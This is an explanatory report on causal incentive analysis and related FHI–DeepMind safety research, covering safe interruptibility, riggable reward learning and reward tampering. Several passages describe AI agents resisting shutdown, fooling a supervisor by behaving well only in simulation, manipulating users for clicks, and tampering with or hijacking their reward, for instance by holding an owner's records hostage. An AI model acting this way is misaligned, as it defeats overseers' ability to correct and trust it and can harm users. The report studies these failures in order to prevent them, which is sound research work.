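# Causal incentive analysis at Oxford and DeepMind before and after the Future of Humanity Institute closed

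## The two institutions and the idea of a causal diagram of incentives

Causal incentive analysis is a method in AI safety research for working out what an AI system stands to gain, given the goal its designers train it on. An analyst draws the system's decision, environment and objective as a diagram in which arrows stand for cause and effect, then examines how the arrows connect. Some patterns show that the system could score better by knowing a certain fact, and others that it could do so by changing something in the world. For instance, a recommendation system might collect more clicks by shifting its users' opinions, which its designers would want to know before training it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper from outside the group that developed the method, classes it as descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive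 to do.

Researchers at two institutions developed the method. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. According to FHI's closing statement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study big questions about the future of civilisation, and it closed on 16 April 2024 after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. DeepMind is an AI company that launched in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and merged it with Google Brain in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind were the causal work's two main authors. In this report, "this line of work" means the papers they and their co-authors wrote on incentive diagrams, the earlier joint FHI and DeepMind research on interrupting AI systems,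 and the later research on agents' goals and world models. The work continued after FHI closed, and Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still list it as a strand of Google DeepMind's safety research.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the work concerns systems that learn from reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes the basic loop. At each step the agent (the learner and decision-maker) receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward over the long run, which can mean passing up a reward now for a larger one later.

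*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a mouse as an example. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is sometimes on the right and sometimes on the left. The state is the mouse's position, the action is left or right, and the reward is, say, 1 for cheese and 0 for none. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it observes. This mouse can't see the cheese in advance, so its policy is just a choice of direction.

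Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese is on the right 80% of the time and the mouse slips 10% of the time. Going right then gets the cheese with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and going left gets it with probability 0.26. If the ice is so bad that the mouse slips 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and the best policy is to head left even though the cheese is still usually on the right. A mouse that keeps repeating whatever has worked should learn the better direction in either case, without being told about the ice. Someone who knows the environment and the reward can therefore often predict the learned behaviour without looking inside the learner, and incentive analysis relies on this.

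The textbook also treats the computation of the reward, by convention, as part of the environment that the agent cannot change arbitrarily, even when the computation happens inside the robot's or animal's own body. That assumption may turn out to be false for a program running on a real computer.

### Causal graphs: seeing, setting and imagining

A causal graph is a set of nodes, one for each variable, joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The version used here comes mostly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

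Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, explain the idea with a sprinkler and a lawn. There is one arrow, from the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. With the sprinkler on, the grass always turns green; with it off, the grass turns green 30% of the time anyway. Each node has its own mechanism (a rule for how its parents in the graph determine it), and multiplying the two mechanisms together gives the probability of every combination:

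$$p(S,G) = p(S)\,p(G \mid S)$$

If you look out and see green grass, the chance that the sprinkler was on rises from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 59%. If you paint the grass green instead, the chance stays at 30%, because painting the grass doesn't affect the sprinkler. Pearl calls setting a variable, rather than observing it, an intervention, and writes it with the operator "do". To compute the effect of do(G = green), you replace the grass's usual mechanism with the constant "green" and leave everything else unchanged.

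You could not have worked this out from the probabilities alone. The same joint distribution can be factored as p(S)p(G | S) or as p(G)p(S | G), and only the direction of the arrow determines which factor to replace. The diagrams therefore have to be causal, and even a large log of a system's past behaviour cannot replace a causal diagram.

A counterfactual is harder still, since it combines what happened with what would have happened. If the sprinkler ran and the lawn turned green, a counterfactual question is whether the lawn would have turned green with the sprinkler off. Answering this takes a structural causal model, in which fixed functions determine every variable in the graph and all the randomness comes from background variables outside it. In this example, the background variable is rain, which falls 30% of the time. The sprinkler is on exactly when it isn't raining, and the grass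 is green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs. Since the sprinkler was on, it wasn't raining, and the probability of rain drops from 30% to zero. The next step is to keep the day dry, switch the sprinkler off by intervention, and run the functions forward. Without rain or the sprinkler, the grass would not have been green.

One reader of that introduction objected that somebody must first divide the world into variables, and that an AI system may divide it differently from a person. The reply was that causality does depend on the chosen variables, but that anybody who runs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results, provided each variable has a definite way of being measured and a definite way of being set. That seems a fair answer for a descriptive language, though the modeller still has to choose good variables.

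### Influence diagrams, turned round

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the discipline of helping people with difficult choices. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates them to the mid-1970s, when they replaced unwieldy decision trees. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) describes them as diagrams that a computer can process and people with no technical training can read.

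An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent things that happen, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually drawn as a dashed line, and it shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The lawn example becomes an influence diagram if a Mr Jones controls the sprinkler. Rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is his decision, green grass is his utility, and a dashed line from rain to sprinkler means that he looks outside first. The sprinkler no longer has a mechanism of its own, so Mr Jones supplies one, which is called his policy. An optimal policy runs the sprinkler when it's dry, and what he does in the rain makes no difference.

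Reinforcement learning fits the same form. Kenton and colleagues draw a single step of it with four nodes: the initial state, the action, the next state and the reward. Arrows run from the initial state and the action to the next state, and from the next state to the reward. An information link runs from the initial state to the action.

The diagram helps a human decision-maker choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) "invert the perspective". They assume that training has already pushed the system towards whatever scores highest, and use the diagram to predict what the system will do. They call the diagram a causal influence diagram when all its arrows represent real cause and effect. Adding functions and random inputs for every node except the decisions produces a structural causal influence model. Adding a policy then turns this into an ordinary structural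 causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as they did in the lawn example.

Such a prediction is reliable only if the trained system is close to optimal for the objective in the diagram and the arrows are right. The authors concede that needing to know the arrows is a limitation, but argue that it matters less here than in most uses of causal models, because many of the arrows follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That is plausible for what a system observes and what it is rewarded for, but much less obvious for how posts affect a person's opinions.

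### d-separation

Whether an observation is worth having depends on where information can travel in the graph. Influence runs only forwards along arrows, but information can also run backwards. Wet ground, for example, is evidence of rain. The test for whether information can get from one variable to another is called d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". You trace every route between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and check whether each node lets information through. That depends on what you have already observed and on which of three ways the arrows meet at the node.

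In a chain, one thing leads to another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses Pearl's example of a burglar who sets off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds nothing once you know that the alarm rang. Observing the middle of a chain therefore blocks it.

In a fork, two things share a cause. For example, the weather affects both the forecast and how green the grass gets. A forecast of rain is therefore evidence about the grass, even though the forecast doesn't affect it. If you already know what the weather will be, the forecast adds no information about the grass, so observing the middle variable also blocks a fork.

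A collider works the other way round, because observing it opens a route that was closed. The alarm is a collider if a small earthquake can also set it off, since two arrows then meet head to head there. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, so if you know nothing about the alarm, news of one is no evidence about the other. But if the alarm rings, you suspect a burglar, and when you then hear that there has been an earthquake, a burglar seems less likely. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) calls this effect "explaining away". Observing something further downstream, such as the security company's call, also opens the route.

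Two variables are d-separated if every route between them is blocked, and they are then independent whatever the probabilities in the model. If some route is open, they are dependent for at least some choice of probabilities. The graph alone can therefore establish that two variables are independent, but it can show only that they may be dependent. The graphical results about incentives have the same limit.

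A 2023 post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in the same series as the sprinkler introduction, returns to the example of Mr Jones's lawn. Mr Jones now knows the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. An open path runs from the forecast through the weather to the grass, but none runs from the newspaper to the grass, so he can ignore the newspaper and water just as well.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

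The most common example in this literature is a system that chooses posts to show a user. Its diagram in *Agent Incentives* has five nodes. The user's original opinions are a chance node, with an arrow to another chance node, the system's model of those opinions. An information link runs from the model to the decision node, the choice of posts. The posts have a direct arrow to clicks, the utility node, and another to the user's influenced opinions, the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. The influenced opinions also depend on the original ones and have an arrow to clicks.

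Posts can thus produce clicks in two ways. The direct way is to show people things they already like, as the designers intended. Posts can also change what users think, which leads them to click more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would produce more clicks. The objective counts clicks regardless of how they came about, so it doesn't favour the direct route, and the system could end up manipulating users without anyone having designed it to.

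A counterfactual can separate the two routes. If the system would show political posts by default, we can ask how many clicks those same posts would get from this user had apolitical posts formed the user's opinions instead. The switch to apolitical posts then affects clicks only through the user's opinions. The formal definition of an incentive to control something uses this kind of nested counterfactual (one hypothetical inside another).

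d-separation applies here too. The system's model of the user is useful because there is an open route from it, back through the original opinions and forward through the influenced ones, to clicks. The original opinions are the middle of a fork, and the system can't observe them. If it could read them directly, the fork would close and the model would be worthless to it.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

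- June 2016: Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind prepare to present joint research on safely interrupting reinforcement learning agents, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016).
- 2016: FHI and DeepMind begin taking turns to host a monthly safety seminar, as the Future of Humanity Institute reports in its news pages.
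- February 2019: Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg of DeepMind release the first version of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*.
- January 2020: Carey, Eric Langlois, Everitt and Legg release *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*.
- 2020: Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising.
- Late 2020: Carey and Everitt found the Causal Incentives Working Group, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto, according to the Future of Humanity Institute.
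- February 2021: *Agent Incentives* appears at the AAAI conference. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists it as superseding the preprints of 2019 and 2020.
- August 2022: DeepMind publishes *Discovering Agents*, on how to tell by experiment whether a system contains an agent.
- April 2023: DeepMind and Google's Brain team become Google DeepMind.
- July 2023: Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, teach the whole approach as a conference tutorial.
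- Late 2023: the faculty decides not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
- 16 April 2024: FHI closes.
- 7 May 2024: Everitt presents Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, at the ICLR conference.
- July 2026: Shah and Farquhar list "Causal Alignment" among the current work of Google DeepMind's safety team.

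## First joint work on interruption and reward learning, 2016 to 2020

The collaboration began in 2016 with *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). They asked how people could keep interrupting a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek the interruptions. They did not use causal diagrams. According to FHI's review of the year, more than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper.

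By the end of 2016, researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and DeepMind were meeting every week, in addition to holding monthly seminars. At the second seminar, according to FHI, Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and FHI's Owain Evans led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group. FHI hired Jan Leike that year, but he soon left for DeepMind, remaining an FHI research associate. FHI also reported that Tom Everitt and Armstrong helped build test environments on subjects such as interruptibility at a 2016 colloquium it co-hosted in Berkeley.

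### Why interruptions can bias a learner

Orseau and Armstrong start with a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. It earns more for carrying because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it back inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it undervalues going outside. It may learn to stay in and sort, which is an unintended result. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

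The Future of Humanity Institute gave another example in its announcement of the paper. Engineers who train a Mars rover on Earth will switch it off and put it back whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to rely on this. Armstrong warned in the same announcement that simply deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data also changes the agent's behaviour in unfortunate ways.

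If an agent observes an interruption as an event in its environment, it will learn about the interruption as part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong therefore modelled interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own policy, so the learning algorithm processes the stop as if the agent had chosen it.

Their interruption scheme has three parts. The function I(h) gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the history h calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button or the robot is near a cliff. The policy π^INT is what the agent does instead, such as standing still. The number θ_t caps the probability that an interruption takes effect at time t. An agent with its own policy π then acts according to a mixture:

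$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Without the cap, people could stop the agent every time it approached a place, and it would never learn what is there. So θ_t starts below one and rises towards one. In one schedule that satisfies the proofs, the agent ignores the button with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. That probability is 1 on the first visit, 1 in 10 on the hundredth and 1 in 1,000 on the millionth. A designer can reduce these probabilities by a constant factor, but not to zero.

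To define safe interruptibility, take the history h_t that the interrupted agent actually produces, and suppose that the interruptions end for good at time t. Let V^π(h_t) be the future reward that the agent's own policy would then collect on average, and V*(h_t) the most that any policy could collect. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π^INT, there is a schedule with θ_t rising to one for which

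$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\big]=0$$

with probability one. Past interruptions then have no lasting effect on what the agent would do if people left it alone. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ makes rewards count for less the later they come. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry of the table towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

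$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{actual}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, s′, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there. An interruption changes the action taken.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a two-state example, using a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, and action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state. In the second state, a gives a reward of 1 again, but an interruption makes the agent take b, which gives no reward. Without interruptions, always choosing a yields a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b in the first state yields 1.8.

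Once Q-learning has converged, its values in the second state are 2 for *a* and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for *b*. Its target for *a* in the first state is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whatever action the agent has to take next. The target for *b* is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent chooses *a*.

If interruptions take effect half the time, Sarsa's next action in the second state is a or b with equal probability. Even with the same values as before, its target for a in the first state averages 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75. This is less than 1.8, and it is still an overestimate, because later interruptions also reduce the values of 2 and 1. The Sarsa agent therefore settles on b and never goes where it can be interrupted. From then on, it earns 0.2 less than the best policy at every step, so it fails even the weaker definition.

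Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a change to one line of code. When computing the target, it draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed. With that change, Sarsa learns the same values it would have learned without interruptions.

These proofs assume that the world is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last assumption is awkward for a safety method, because those actions include the ones the button is meant to prevent. The Future of Humanity Institute reported in 2016 that Armstrong and Orseau were planning a sequel on agents that cannot explore fully because of interruptions.

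Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. They present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The counterexample is narrow because the override sits inside the agent and is missing from the agent's model of the world. The agent therefore plans as if its choices will always take effect, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has worked out that people sometimes override it.

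The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Armstrong was also an associate, described the paper as formalising one part of corrigibility, the property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it. That part is indifference to interruption. A safely interruptible robot keeps going out in the rain as if nobody will ever fetch it, so it has no reason to prepare for being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong left such preparation for future work, giving the example of an agent that people stop every night at two o'clock and that should put its tasks in order first.

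### Learning a reward function while pursuing it

The 2016 paper assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function. Designers often can't do this, so the agent has to learn from people what to pursue. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that act on what they have learned so far while they are still learning. The other two authors were Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and only Armstrong gave FHI as an affiliation. The funders included DeepMind, the Leverhulme Trust, MIRI and a programme named after Alexander Tamas.

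The danger is that the agent can influence which reward function it learns. In the paper's example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. An agent that maximises whichever reward function it ends up with would therefore prefer the answer "banker".

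Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent only finds out those facts. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each possible world μ, such that for every complete history h

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

If the child knows that the parents agree, but doesn't know what they agree on, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

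A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to learn. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the mother is certain to say "banker" while the father is certain to say "doctor". The child then chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

Some processes are unriggable but can still be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. Now consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it is certain to adopt the banker function, so that must be the true reward function in this world. If the child asks the father, the true function must be the doctor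 function. No fixed P(R | μ) can satisfy both requirements, so the child can influence the process by choosing which parent to ask.

Being unriggable is therefore weaker protection than it looks. The paper describes an agent that will play chess as White or Black, depending on a coin flip, and is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

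The main theorem shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same expected reward function after every complete history and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. This equivalence is of limited comfort because the matching process can rely on reward functions that nobody would have chosen, even though they average out correctly. In the example of the child with two independent parents, if both parents would answer "banker", the true reward in the matching process is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. If the parents would disagree, it is half of each.

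A second theorem shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to act in a way that is certain to earn less reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that in the case of the disagreeing parents, asking the mother reduces the reward by one point under either function. The child still asks her, because the reward is then 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, although asking her is worse whether the child should be a banker or a doctor.

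Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learning in a four-by-three grid, averaging over 1,000 runs. The money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start, the father is nearer than the mother, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent splits its reward equally between the two functions until it has asked, then adopts the first answer it gets. A "counterfactual" agent treats as correct the answer the mother would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default route to her. The researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer.

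| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
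| Either answer, but they agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent has enough information to predict the answer, and it does better by its own measure if it never asks.

The counterfactual method works for any learning process. It amounts to telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there. The method reduces flexibility. The authors concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

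The paper already drew causal graphs, in which the problem appears as a directed path from the agent's policy to its reward function. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggested defining both properties as causal effects. A process would be uninfluenceable if the agent's decision had no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggable if it had no effect on average. Carey offered this as a guess, but it fits the example of the independent parents. Switching parents changes the outcome in both worlds where they disagree, but the two changes cancel out.

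### How different algorithms respond to overrides

Safe interruptibility specifies what an agent should do in the long run, but not what it would gain by interfering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) criticized this omission in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that interfere with the source of their reward, writing that Orseau and Armstrong "do not spell out how this affects agent incentives". Langlois and Everitt (2021) used the new causal tools to supply the missing analysis of incentives in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Neither Langlois nor Everitt was at FHI, but they thanked Carey and Orseau for feedback.

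Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can represent interruptions and other cases, such as a damaged motor, a rule that forbids certain moves, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

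An agent that loses reward through such overrides could respond in two ways. It could steer towards situations where overrides matter less, for instance by disabling the off switch or hiding. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Or it could shape its policy to avoid triggering the override at that moment, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

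To find out which algorithms have these incentives, they draw the decision problem that each algorithm solves, which can differ from the world it trains in. The override rule is a chance node with an arrow to the policy, because a learning algorithm in effect turns each override rule into a policy. The policy can respond to the rule only if the rule also has a path to some reward that avoids the policy. If the two paths meet before the policy has affected any state, the diagram allows the policy incentive. If they meet at a state or later, it allows the state incentive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the diagram, since the arrow into the policy could suggest that the agent sees the override before acting.

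Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that score well, maximise the reward that actually arrives. They have both incentives. Q-learning has neither. Its equation for the value of an action,

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

doesn't contain P_A at all, so its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. The proof is a single line, and Langlois and Everitt rightly count it among their more significant results, because it extends the 2016 finding from interruptions to any override whatsoever.

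Sarsa splits into two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa did, and reaches the same result as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken. It takes future overrides into account but ignores any override of its current action, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive. Its equations have no solution in some problems, but when a solution exists, the algorithm converges to it.

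Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns about the policy it is following, contrary to an earlier explanation. Researchers had thought that how an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether it learns about its own policy, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does.

The main experiment is a small game about oversight. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before any real attempt, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy, and if it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, with a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of a given algorithm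 produced the same policy. They also ran two tests that Leike and colleagues had designed at DeepMind in 2017. In one, the agent can disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves become random. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the oversight game.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
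|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The evolution strategy needed far more training, but it learned to fool the supervisor by behaving well in simulation and cheating outside it. Langlois and Everitt compare this to the "treacherous turn" described by Bostrom, FHI's founder. The supervisor catches Q-learning cheating in simulation every time. For Langlois and Everitt, this arguably makes Q-learning the better agent, since its failures show the overseer that the reward is flawed.

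No algorithm passed both of the other tests, the off switch and the whisky. An algorithm that ignores overrides leaves the off switch alone, but for the same reason it doesn't account for the whisky's effect on its actions. A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by treating drunkenness as a change in the world instead of an override, so that Q-learning learns to avoid getting drunk. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result was also unreliable, since individual runs switched between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

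The proofs cover agents that store their values in a table, but not methods that adjust a policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong had said in 2016 that it was unclear whether such methods could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning kept choosing the best one and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54. Its behaviour matched none of the patterns in the theory, and Langlois and Everitt left it for future work.

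That gap matters more now because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. Researchers mostly rely on tests for those systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request mid-task and records whether the agent complies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles for AI agents and advises developers to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, where it doesn't depend on the agent having learned to be indifferent.

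## Reward tampering, 2018 to 2022

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with whatever computes it. AI researchers often call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could press a button to stimulate themselves, and soon forgot to eat and sleep.

Everitt worked on this problem before he used influence diagrams. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, modelled agents whose reward is sometimes wrong, for example when a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward in a state worth little. Standard learning methods did badly even under strong simplifying assumptions. The paper was a collaboration between DeepMind and the Australian National University (ANU), where Everitt was then based.

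### Sorting the failures with a graph

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter moved on to a general classification of what can go wrong with a reward. Marcus Hutter was at ANU, and Everitt was by then at DeepMind as well. They credited Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, with "the initial idea to structure different types of 'wireheading'", and Pedro Ortega with help on the causal graphs.

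The method is to draw a graph of everything the agent can influence, including parts of the agent itself, and then check whether the designers could have got each node wrong, whether it could mislead, and whether the agent could change it.

Take an agent whose designers wrote its reward function in advance. The state of the world determines what the agent observes, the reward function turns the observation into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state, but its actions might also reach any of the later nodes:

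- A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime could short-circuit its cameras, which corrupts the observation.
- An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could write an update that always gives full marks, which corrupts the reward function.
- A program that looks after a computer could find the variable that holds its reward and increase it, then encrypt the machine so that nobody can lower it again. This corrupts the reward signal.

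Replacing the reward function with a person doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a fingerprint-locked remote control over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum.

They also define misalignment as a quantity. It is the average gap between the agent's utility and the designer's, over the histories the agent actually produces, with both utilities on a common scale. They then prove that

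$$\text{value to the designer} \;\ge\; \text{value by the agent's own measure} \;-\; \text{misalignment}$$

A capable agent with little misalignment must therefore be useful, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this when misalignment is large. A weak agent with a badly chosen reward may still do useful work, and Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems of the time were like this.

Their report now carries a note that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* supersedes it. That paper came out in 2019 and appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2021. Everitt and colleagues list only DeepMind and ANU as their affiliations, and they thank Ord, Armstrong and Carey, among many others, for discussions and suggestions. Oxford researchers thus contributed an organising idea and comments but were not authors.

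### Intended and observed reward, in a grid of rocks and diamonds

The 2019 paper distinguishes the reward function the designers intend, with parameters Θ\*, from the one running at time t, with parameters Θ_t. In state S_t, the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ\*), but the agent receives the observed reward, R(S_t; Θ_t).

The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the observed reward is

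$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with the signs reversed. If it walks over the user's square, the user corrects both values. The grid also has a square for each value, and the agent flips a value's sign by stepping on its square.

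Suppose, for illustration, that there are one diamond and two rocks, and that the goal area can hold all three. The rewards per step, once the objects are in place, are:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, then brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks round the user, then brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond value to +1, avoids the user and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

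A standard agent maximises observed reward, so it will choose the last row. It tampers by rewriting one parameter and by avoiding the person who would have corrected the other.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function without changing it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the function by breaking one of the conditions under which the designers expected it to be right, such as "the agent doesn't walk round the user". An ordinary description of states, actions and rewards doesn't mark those conditions, so the modeller has to add them.

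The diagram shows tampering as a path from the agent's action through the later reward function to the reward. The intended path runs through the state of the world instead. Under a graphical test that Everitt, Carey and others were developing at the same time, an agent can have an instrumental goal of changing something only if that thing lies on a path from its decision to its reward. Tampering therefore cannot be an instrumental goal if its path is missing, but the presence of the path shows only that tampering might increase the reward. Most of the paper's remedies remove a path.

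### Judging the future by the present reward function

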